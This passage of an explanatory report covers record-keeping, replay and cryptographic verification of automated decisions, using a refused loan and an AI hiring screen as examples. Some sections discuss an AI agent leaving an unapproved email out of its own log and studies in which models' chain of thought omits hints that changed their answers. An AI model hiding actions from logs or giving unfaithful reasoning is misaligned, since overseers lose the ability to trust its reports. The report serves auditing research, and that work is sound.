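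Cobbe and colleagues suggest that organisations keep records that are accurate, complete, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for them. A regulator looking for discrimination will need different material from an applicant who wants to correct a mistake. They don't want organisations to record everything, because too much information can hide what matters, accidentally or deliberately. They also insist on recording what staff actually do, because this often differs from the written procedure.

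This is a method for deciding what to keep, and the paper doesn't test it on a working system. It leaves the format of the records to future guidance, and it acknowledges that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

### When is a record good enough?

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, takes up the question of format. Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, calls a record *sufficient* if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

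- *explain* why the decision-maker reached that result;
- *bound* it, which means knowing what people may and may not rely on it for;
- *re-derive* it, or see exactly why that is impossible;
- *challenge* it.

It is easy to forget to record the limits of what a decision means. Another department might read "refused" as "cannot be trusted with credit", when it means only that the estimated risk for this loan was above 0.50 on 3 November.

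Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record left each one unanswered. The lender's nine fields cover most of them, but three additions would help. The lender could state that the refusal does not show that the applicant would default or could not afford a smaller loan. It could explain that the refusal depends on both late payments being correct and less than 24 months old, so that the applicant knows to apply again after 20 November. It could also name the team that handles corrections.

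Brandes designed the questions for claims that are open to dispute, and tried them on a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph and a change to a clinical-trial registry. None of these is a decision about a person's application. In Brandes's view, an ordinary event log is enough when nothing was in doubt. The registry example used a fixed rule, but Brandes still counted it as disputable because people could object to the choice of rule. A loan refusal based on a fixed threshold seems disputable for the same reason.

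The paper's most useful contribution is to separate four properties that people tend to confuse.

| Property | What it means | Who or what can check it | How the loan record could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The required parts are present and agree with one another | Software | The threshold field is blank |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough to use | A reader | The route for complaints is "contact the responsible department" |
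| Fidelity | The record is true | Somebody with evidence from outside the record | The record gives a threshold of 0.50, but the system used 0.45 |
| Merits | The decision was right | Somebody who examines the decision itself | The record is perfect, but the threshold is unreasonable |

*Fidelity* here means the truth of a record, not the agreement between an explanation and a model. A sufficient record must be adequate and true, but the decision it describes can still be wrong, in which case the record allows somebody to find the mistake.

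Brandes wrote two artificial records that both pass every automatic check. The first truthfully describes a mistake by a system that was supposed to flag changes made after a clinical trial had started. The system read the start date but never compared it with the date of the change, so it flagged a change made before the start. A reader can find the mistake by applying the rule to the evidence listed in the record. The second record reads convincingly but falsely describes a disputed label as unanimous. A reader could discover this only from another source, such as the labelling platform's own log.

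Automatic checks can also miss much simpler problems. Brandes made 164 faulty records, each with one fault, in a format that Brandes had published earlier. The format's own validation rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were blank. Three further checks caught the remaining faults, but this proves little because Brandes designed both the faults and the checks.

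### A test on 25 real statements

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services that restrict somebody's content or account must state their reasons. Online platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them on 16 November 2026. Brandes compared the ten questions with the database's format and then with 25 actual statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and some national marketplaces.

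| Question | Does the format have room for the answer? | Full answers, out of 25 | Full answers on a stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | Partly | 7 | 1 |
| Why was it not already settled? | No | 0 | 0 |
| What material did the decision use? | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 | 1 |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Yes | 25 | 25 |
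| What does the result not establish? | Partly | 0 | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No | 1 | 0 |
| Can anyone re-derive it? | No | 0 | 0 |
| How can anyone challenge it? | No | 0 | 0 |

In 18 of the 25 statements, or 24 on the stricter reading, the platform didn't explain anywhere in the free text why the content broke the rule. The format has a field for this explanation, and Brandes had expected most platforms to use it properly. Most of the 18 statements just restated the category or described the process. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the decision date so that the upload would work.

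These numbers come from a very small sample, and 23 of the statements date from a single day. Brandes had a language model grade the statements under written rules. A separate language-model agent reviewed the grades, which led to one round of revision, and Brandes then checked them. No independent person graded the statements. The stricter reading, which emerged only after the first 13 statements had been read, accepts only a statement of fact about the particular item, so "Photo Quality Issue" no longer counts as a full answer. The gap between 7 and 1 shows how much the result depends on which reading is used. The sample can't show how common poor statements are among the 4.7 billion, but it shows that a required field doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

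The public database also has no field for how to challenge a decision, so the lack of this information there does not show that platforms failed to give it to users. The law requires platforms to tell affected users how to seek redress, but Brandes did not examine the statements that users received.

A lender could easily end up with similar records. If its software forces officers to give a reason for every change, some will just type "see file", so somebody has to read a sample of the entries.

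### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or have one developed and market it or put it into service under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one. A lender that builds its own model is both. Three articles, in the Act as adopted in 2024, set out the duties:

- Under Article 12, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events, or *logs*, throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.
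- Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatically generated logs that they control. The period has to suit the system's purpose and be at least six months.
- Under Article 26(6), deployers have the same duty for the logs they control, also with a minimum of six months.

Other EU or national law can set a different period, and both retention articles mention data protection law in particular. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance have to keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires, so a bank has to check that law too.

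Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that recognises faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Credit scoring has no such list, so a lender could plausibly satisfy the article with logs that help engineers monitor risks but leave out the threshold an applicant would want to know.

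The amended Article 113, in the Official Journal of the European Union, applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, which include recruitment and creditworthiness. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the exemption for existing systems covers a type and model of system rather than each copy. If a supplier lawfully sells a scoring system to one lender before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others afterwards without taking on the new duties.

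A lender that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum could delete them before a refused applicant has found a lawyer to dispute the decision.

California requires employers to keep records for longer than the EU's six-month minimum. Since 1 October 2025, its employment-discrimination regulations have required them to keep data from automated decision systems for four years after creating the record or making the employment decision, whichever is later. This covers the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to develop or customise it for that employer.

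### Unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems. The 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes a log entry that can contain a time, source, event type, data and severity level. The data can include input features and output values, and an officer's override can be logged as a separate event. The draft makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is a good reason to review the choice after the first complaints.

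ISO/IEC 24970 does not seem to have been published yet. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) wrote in June that it had just reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft.

Its European companion, EN 18229-1, is further behind. It takes much of its technical content from the international standard, connects that content to the AI Act, and has separate requirements on choosing events, retention and privacy. The European standards bodies sent the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026. Serbia's member closed its consultation on 27 July, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists a publication date of 30 May 2027.

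So far the EU has formally recognised only one standard under the Act, EN 18286. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers who follow it are presumed to meet Article 17, on quality management. The presumption doesn't cover logging. The lender can't count on a further delay either. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If EN 18229-1 appears on time, companies will have about six months to adopt it.

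### What record-keeping costs

Storage is the cheapest part for a lender that uses only numbers and short texts. Four kilobytes hold about 4,000 characters, which is more than the record in the table needs. For ten million decisions,

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 4\ \text{kB} = 40\ \text{GB}$$

which fits on a memory stick. If each record also includes a 2-megabyte image, such as a scan of the employer's letter, the total is 500 times as large:

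$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 2\ \text{MB} = 20\ \text{TB}$$

At an assumed price of 2 US cents per gigabyte per month, the lender would pay 80 cents a month for the records alone and about $400 more for the images. Backup copies would multiply both figures. If the lender made ten million decisions a year and kept everything for four years, it would eventually hold 80 terabytes of images.

The model belongs in a separate archive. If the lender copied a 50-megabyte model file into each of ten million records, the copies would take up 500 terabytes. Storing each version once and putting only the version number in each record would take almost no space.

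Privacy is a larger concern. The GDPR's principle of *data minimisation* allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a purpose, and a related principle limits how long they may keep it. But an auditor would often like the lender to have kept more, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter in a dispute. Refused applicants are in an especially awkward position, because the lender keeps records of their incomes and debts in case they complain, even though they never became customers.

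The lender can reduce the conflict, but each option has a drawback. It could delete the scanned letters after a year and keep only the values the model read from them. This would eventually remove nearly all of the 20 terabytes, but nobody could then discover that the model had misread "of indefinite duration". If the lender removed everything that identifies the applicant, it could still monitor the model's average performance, but it couldn't answer an applicant who asks about their own refusal. Replacing names with codes and storing the key separately is probably the best compromise. The lender can still find a person's record, but the data remain personal, so the GDPR still applies.

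A single store of every applicant's finances is attractive to thieves, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may also interest police and those running surveillance programmes. They recommend encrypting the records, strictly limiting access and logging who looked at what, though the log must then be managed too.

Staff time can easily cost more than storage. Suppose officers change something in 5% of the ten million cases and take one minute each time to write down the reason. That adds up to 500,000 minutes, or about 8,300 hours, which is roughly a year's work for five people. The lender could save most of that time by offering a menu of standard reasons, but officers in a hurry may just pick the first option.

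### How people behave when they keep records

Record-keeping can also change the behaviour it is meant to document. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about records kept for accountability. According to Brandes's summary of the results, most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation described it as positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into more favourable categories or falsified records outright. In one account, somebody changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

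The survey relies on what people chose to report, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. Records could also mislead without anyone falsifying them. If loan officers know that auditors count how often they overrule the model, they may stop overruling it, and the records would then suggest that the model rarely needs correcting.

Requiring more fields would not solve this, since people can falsify those too. Brandes recommends checking the records against others that the decision-maker doesn't write. For the refused loan, the credit agency should have its own log of what it sent on 2 November. If the lender later changed two late payments to three to make the refusal look safer, the agency's log would still show two.

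## Can a recorded decision be re-run, and can the record be trusted?

*Replay* means running the stored model again on the stored inputs to check whether it gives the same output. For the refused loan, an auditor would run model 7 on the application and expect log-odds of +0.50. If the result matches, the auditor knows that this model gives this applicant this score, and can then change inputs to see what would have led to approval. If it doesn't match, something in the record is wrong or missing.

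### What replay needs

The inputs alone are not enough. To replay a decision from 3 November 2026, the lender also needs:

- the exact model file, since "model 7" is useless if somebody has overwritten the file of that name;
- the preprocessing code that turned the payslip and the credit file into three features;
- the versions of all other software that the model and this code rely on;
- outside data as they stood that day, such as the credit agency's file and any table of district boundaries;
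- the date of the decision, which sets the 24-month window for late payments;
- the random seed, if chance played any part.

A decision could depend on chance if, say, the lender picks one refusal in fifty at random to send to a second officer. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law-review article on checking automated decisions, therefore recommends building systems whose random choices all follow from one recorded seed. It also warns that an operator could try many seeds and keep the one that gives the result it wants. The seed should therefore come from a source the operator doesn't control, such as a public draw or a trusted third party.

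Some systems adjust the model after every case. For those, the lender would have to store each version, or the starting version and every update in order.

An auditor who wants to know why the lender refused this applicant should replay the decision with the stored model file, which doesn't require retraining. Retraining would need the original data, the split between training and test cases, the engineers' settings and the random seeds, and organisations easily lose these (Amsterdam couldn't reproduce the data split for its welfare-fraud model). Even with all of them, a retrained model may differ slightly from the one that made the decision. Retraining helps with other questions, such as whether errors in the old data gave the late-payments curve its shape.

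### When a tiny difference reverses the decision

A replay can give a slightly different score even when nobody has done anything wrong. Computers store most decimal fractions as close approximations, so the order in which software adds numbers can change the last digit. Suppose an applicant's terms are +0.1 for income, +0.2 for the debt ratio and +0.3 for late payments, the starting value is −0.6, and the software refuses anyone whose log-odds are above zero. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, the result depends on the order:

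| Order of addition | Sum of the three terms | Log-odds after subtracting 0.6 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, ratio, late payments | 0.6000000000000001 | About 0.0000000000000001 | Refuse |
| Ratio, late payments, income | 0.6 | 0 | Approve |

A software update that reorders the features could therefore turn a refusal into an approval. This is very rare for a small additive model. Suppose a fifth of the lender's ten million applicants have log-odds spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. Even in less precise 32-bit arithmetic, with errors around 0.0000001, fewer than one of the ten million would be close enough to the threshold for rounding to change the decision. Large neural networks add up far more numbers, and Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that their results change with the program that does the arithmetic and with how many requests it processes together. This is one reason language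 models can give different outputs for the same input.

Differences in the data are more dangerous. Suppose another applicant earns 31,000 and repays 12,410 a year, a debt ratio of 0.4003. The lender's curve gives +0.5 for ratios above 0.40 and +0.3 for the rest, and this applicant's other terms total −0.4. The log-odds are +0.1, so the lender refuses the loan. If the record keeps only two decimal places of the ratio, the replay uses 0.40, gets −0.1 and approves the loan. The lender should store features exactly as the model received them.

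Before the replay, the auditor should set the largest score difference that still counts as a match. The auditor should also report any change in the decision, no matter how small the score difference that caused it.

A more serious weakness of a match is that the lender could have changed the inputs and the score together. If somebody changes the number of late payments from two to three and stores the model's new score, the replay will still match.

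### Making later changes visible

Engineers can make such changes detectable with a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short code called a *hash*. The same data always give the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two different records with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it:

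$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

where $r_i$ is record number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function. Here is a chain of three records. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after somebody alters record 1 and repairs the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two late payments; refused | 7c1e | e09b |
| 2. No late payments; approved | 42d8 | 5f30 |
| 3. One late payment; refused | b6a3 | 1d77 |

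Suppose somebody at the lender changes record 1 to three late payments. Its hash becomes e09b, but record 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so software can detect the change. To hide it, the person has to put e09b into record 2. That changes record 2's own hash from 42d8 to 5f30, which no longer matches the hash stored in record 3, so the person has to change every later record too.

A computer can repair a whole chain very quickly, so a chain that only the lender holds proves almost nothing. Giving the latest hash to an outsider protects against this. If a regulator received b6a3 on the evening of 3 November, it will notice that the repaired chain ends in 1d77. A hash deposited this way is called a *checkpoint*. The lender can still rewrite anything it recorded after the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints are safer than monthly ones.

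A checkpoint also shows that the record existed by a certain date. American courts judge a public agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later. Brandes points out that a reader can't tell even an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation.

A chain is awkward for an auditor who wants to check one old record, because the check has to run through every later one. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With three records, the lender first calculates a hash for each, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$, and then

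$$a = H(\ell_1, \ell_2), \qquad \text{root} = H(a, \ell_3)$$

It deposits only the root. To check record 1, the auditor receives that record, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$. The auditor calculates $\ell_1$, combines it with $\ell_2$ to get $a$, combines $a$ with $\ell_3$, and compares the result with the deposited root, without ever seeing the other two applicants' finances. For ten million records, the check needs at most 24 extra hashes, which is under a kilobyte with common 32-byte hashes.

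The fields in a loan record have so few plausible values that somebody could guess them, hash each guess and look for a match with the record's hash. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

### Committing to a rule in advance

A refused applicant may also suspect that the lender made up its rule after seeing the application. The lender could disprove this by publishing the model, but would rather not reveal it to competitors or to applicants who might game it. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to check the rule while keeping it secret.

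The method begins with a *cryptographic commitment*. The lender turns the model file into a short code and publishes the code with a reliable date. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the lender can't later claim that the code came from a different model. The lender makes similar commitments to each applicant's inputs and to the decision.

It then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, data that lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning why. Here the statement is that the committed model, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed decision. Roughly, the lender's software writes each step of the calculation as an equation, commits to all the numbers, and answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. If the applicant sues, a court can still order the lender to open the envelopes and can check the contents against the published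 codes.

Commitments alone would be weaker, because a lender could commit to meaningless data or claim to have lost the key. A court would then know only that something was wrong.

Kroll and colleagues call the property they want to prove *procedural regularity*. It means the lender fixed its rule before it knew the inputs, applied the same rule to everyone, and can reproduce the results. A proof can also cover a counterfactual test, for example that the score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. But a rule can meet this standard and still be illegal or foolish. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs were true. If the lender committed to an income of 13,000 instead of 31,000 because of a typing error, the proof will still be valid. The applicant could catch this mistake if the lender gave them the key to the envelope that holds their data.

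### What the proofs cost

Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that their methods could be inefficient for some applications. In 2025, these methods still looked far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 2,646 seconds per *token*, a word or piece of a word, for a model with 7 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token.

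Newer systems prove a long text all at once. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved the output of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Solberg's Sable proves the output of models about 260 times as large, and Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles a model with 400 billion parameters. The table gives Solberg's comparison of their times.

| System | Model | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time | Hardware |
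|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 124 million | Not stated | 21.8 s | 16 CPU cores |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | One H100 GPU |

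The newer GPUs account for part of the improvement, and some recent systems are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger version, with only 16 tokens of text.

Proving a model's run still takes far more computation than the run itself. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). One proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Sable's factor is about 90 against standard software, and Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If the lender used such a model to read ten million employers' letters and proved every reading, it would pay $640,000 and store about 1,400 terabytes of proofs.

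The lender can wait, though, and prove only disputed decisions, plus perhaps a random sample, if it commits to the model and the inputs when it makes each decision and keeps both. A proof for the additive model that scores the loan should take a tiny fraction of these amounts, because the model only looks up a few values and adds them.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve hides the model's parameters but not its design. About 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters, so Solberg recommends Sable for models that are already public. But a Sable proof covers the whole reply, while FlashProve by default checks only one token. One token could be enough for a lender that asks a model "Is this a permanent contract?" and accepts only yes or no.

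### Proving the model that actually runs

These proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because floating-point results aren't fixed precisely enough to prove. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that providers don't run that version. When the version they do run gives a different answer, an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. Solberg's solution is to serve the whole-number version to customers, but its preferred next token matches the original Qwen2.5 model's at only 86.3% of positions, although two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

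Song leaves the provider's software alone and checks random samples of its calculations, allowing for rounding. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is false, $k$ samples catch it with probability

$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k$$

If half the work is false, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in $2^{105}$, too small for a provider to succeed by retrying until it gets lucky. But with Song's default settings, a provider can falsify just under half of the work without being caught, because the method is meant to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Song explicitly doesn't try to prevent small changes to the output. A lender that changed a single "yes" to "no" would probably go undetected, so a proof of the complete calculation is much stronger for individual decisions.

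*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work further by storing the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and checking only those along a path through the network. Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proofs about training take from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, but each proof covers only a 512-token challenge.

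### What a perfect log can leave out

These methods protect only records that exist. If the lender's software refuses some applicants before it creates a record, the hash chain will still be unbroken, every checkpoint will match and every recorded decision will replay correctly.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proved that no amount of checking such a log can solve this. They write about *agents*, AI systems that act on their own, but the argument applies to any log. Suppose an agent sent two emails, both with a person's approval. Now suppose it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. A verdict that a person approved every email would be wrong in the second case. The only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and outside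 checkpoints don't help, because the missing email never entered the log they protect.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out entries but never invents them. It also assumes that independent record-keepers are accurate, which won't always be true.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented law-firm case. The agent's log is signed, its hash chain is intact, and it lists three external emails with attachments in March. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The discrepancy doesn't prove that the agent broke the rules, because a person may have used the same account, but someone reading only the agent's log would not have known there was a discrepancy to investigate.

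A claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. If the approval log is complete, one external email that the agent sent without a logged approval disproves the claim "a person approves every external email". Confirming the claim requires evidence that no unapproved email is missing from the record.

Zhao and colleagues recommend stating a claim precisely before looking at any records: which policy it refers to, which actions and dates it covers, which records would settle it, who writes them, and how to reach the verdict. The lender might claim that an officer confirmed every refusal in November before the applicant received it. The evidence would include the officers' confirmations and a list of refusals that doesn't come from the scoring software.

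Experiments suggest the problem is common. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote the record. The best of the AI and human readers who examined altered records noticed only half of the alterations. In a test that Zhao and colleagues cite, a hash chain detected none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28.

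### What outsiders can add

Outsiders can help in several ways, which protect against different failures:

| Outside help | Record altered later | Record lost or withheld | Decision never recorded | Record false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the latest hash | Detects it | Detects it but can't restore the record | No help | No help |
| Holds a full copy | Detects it | Restores it | No help | No help |
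| Keeps its own record of the events | Detects it for the facts it recorded | Restores part of it | Detects it | Detects it for the facts it recorded |

The credit agency's log can reveal missing decision records as well as an altered late payment. If the agency sent 10,412 files in November and the lender has only 10,398 decision records, somebody has to explain the other 14, which may belong to applicants who withdrew. An auditor should also look for decision records with no matching request to the agency, which are suspicious too. But the log cannot reveal missing records for people the lender turned away before requesting a file.

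Applicants could close that gap, since they know that they applied. If the lender sent each applicant a receipt when they applied, and later the hashes that link their record to the deposited root, they could check that the record was in the tree. Many would never check, but the lender couldn't know in advance who would.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

An American lawsuit shows why it matters who holds a copy. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides Leon's family wanted the detailed data the car had recorded around the crash, but Tesla said it didn't have them.

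A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer and showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding evidence. Tesla admitted mistakes but denied deliberately hiding anything. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash, which left the company liable for about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

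This dispute was about whether the data still existed and who had them, and a hash chain would not have settled that. The plaintiffs succeeded because the car's computer had survived and their specialist could examine it. Tesla's software had written both copies, though, so the recovered one could show that Tesla had received the data but could not reveal anything the car had never recorded.

The lender could avoid a similar search by sending applicants a copy of their decision record with the refusal. Applicants would then have the inputs and the score even if the lender lost its copy, and the deposited root would show that they hadn't altered theirs.

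## What can be recorded when a language model decides?

The lender's model uses only three numbers, so the applicant can learn a great deal from a copy of the decision record. A language model takes whole documents as input and has no fixed list of features, so its record has to contain much more.

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applications for a job as an accounts clerk. The employer's software sends the model instructions, the job advert and an applicant's CV. The model can also use a *tool*, a function that the software runs when the model outputs a request for it. Here the tool searches the company's files and returns the hiring manager's notes on the vacancy. The model writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and the word "reject", and a recruiter confirms the rejection.

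The employer needs the general fields described for the loan, such as the time and any other rules that applied. It also needs these items:

| Item | What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Instructions, advert and CV, exactly as sent | Nobody can tell that the instructions favoured local applicants |
| Tool calls and results | Each search, in order, and what it returned or failed to return | An auditor can't tell whether the model looked for the notes or found them |
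| Retrieved text | The words of the manager's notes, not a link | The manager edits the notes, and the link shows the new version |
| Model version | The exact dated name, not "latest" | An auditor tests a different model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and any random seed | A replay varies more or less than the original did |
| Output | Reasoning, answer and any discarded attempts | Somebody could ask repeatedly and keep the preferred answer |
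| Human action | What the recruiter saw, changed and confirmed | The recruiter may never have opened the CV |

Software usually assembles the prompt from templates, so the employer should store the finished prompt. This takes little space. An application with 5,000 tokens is about 20 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would fill about 2 gigabytes.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, which the software converts into a probability:

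$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The lower the *temperature* $T$, the more often it picks the highest-scoring token. "Temperature zero" means always picking that token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text.

In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, as Horace He showed in September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After such a split, the responses can diverge further because the model is continuing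 different texts.

The underlying cause is the rounding problem described for replay, in which the order of addition changes the last digits of a sum. The order depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. When there are few requests, the server may split one long sum among several processors to keep them all busy, whereas with many requests each processor can do a whole sum by itself. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers assumed that the order varied because a GPU's processors finish at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on one GPU gave identical results every time. Different hardware or software versions can also change the digits, so an employer that runs its own model should record those too.

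Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes them *batch-invariant*. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had done little to optimise the new code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the method the same month.

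If the employer's server doesn't work this way, one replay proves little, so an auditor should run the stored prompt many times. If the model rejects the applicant in 196 of 200 runs, the recorded decision was typical. If it does so in 104, the rejection was close to a coin toss, and the applicant has good reason to complain even though the record is accurate.

### When only the supplier has the model

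Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, so an employer that uses one can keep the file and replay decisions for as long as it likes. If the employer reaches the model only through a supplier, it can resend the prompt while the supplier still offers that version. But it doesn't control the batch size or the hardware, and it usually can't check that the model behind the name is unchanged. Young (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 through an online service for *Lie to Me*, and the results differed greatly from an earlier study's. An unannounced update to the model was one possible reason.

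Once the supplier retires the model, the employer has only the stored output, and a newer version is a poor substitute for the retired one. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to screen 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured those with Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant difference. An auditor who used the 2026 model to investigate a rejection from 2023 would probably miss the older model's bias.

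Gao and colleagues assumed that decisions are deterministic at temperature zero, but the Feynman experiment contradicts this. Some of the 1,396 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently may therefore reflect noise. Noise should favour each group about equally often, but 953 of these pairs favoured the white-sounding name and only 443 favoured the other. The average gap is therefore believable, but a difference within a single pair is weak evidence that the name affected the decision.

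The employer can prepare by testing a sample of its decisions while the model is still available and storing the results. It could also negotiate a right for auditors to use retired versions. A dispute can easily continue after a model is retired. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, which sells screening software, to face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

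### Does the stored reasoning explain the decision?

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes before its answer. This text looks like the explanation an applicant wants, but the employer may not receive all of it. Developers may withhold the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

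Even the full text may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not reflect what actually determined the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

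$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the switched answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long reasoning is not necessarily complete.

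Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. They also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
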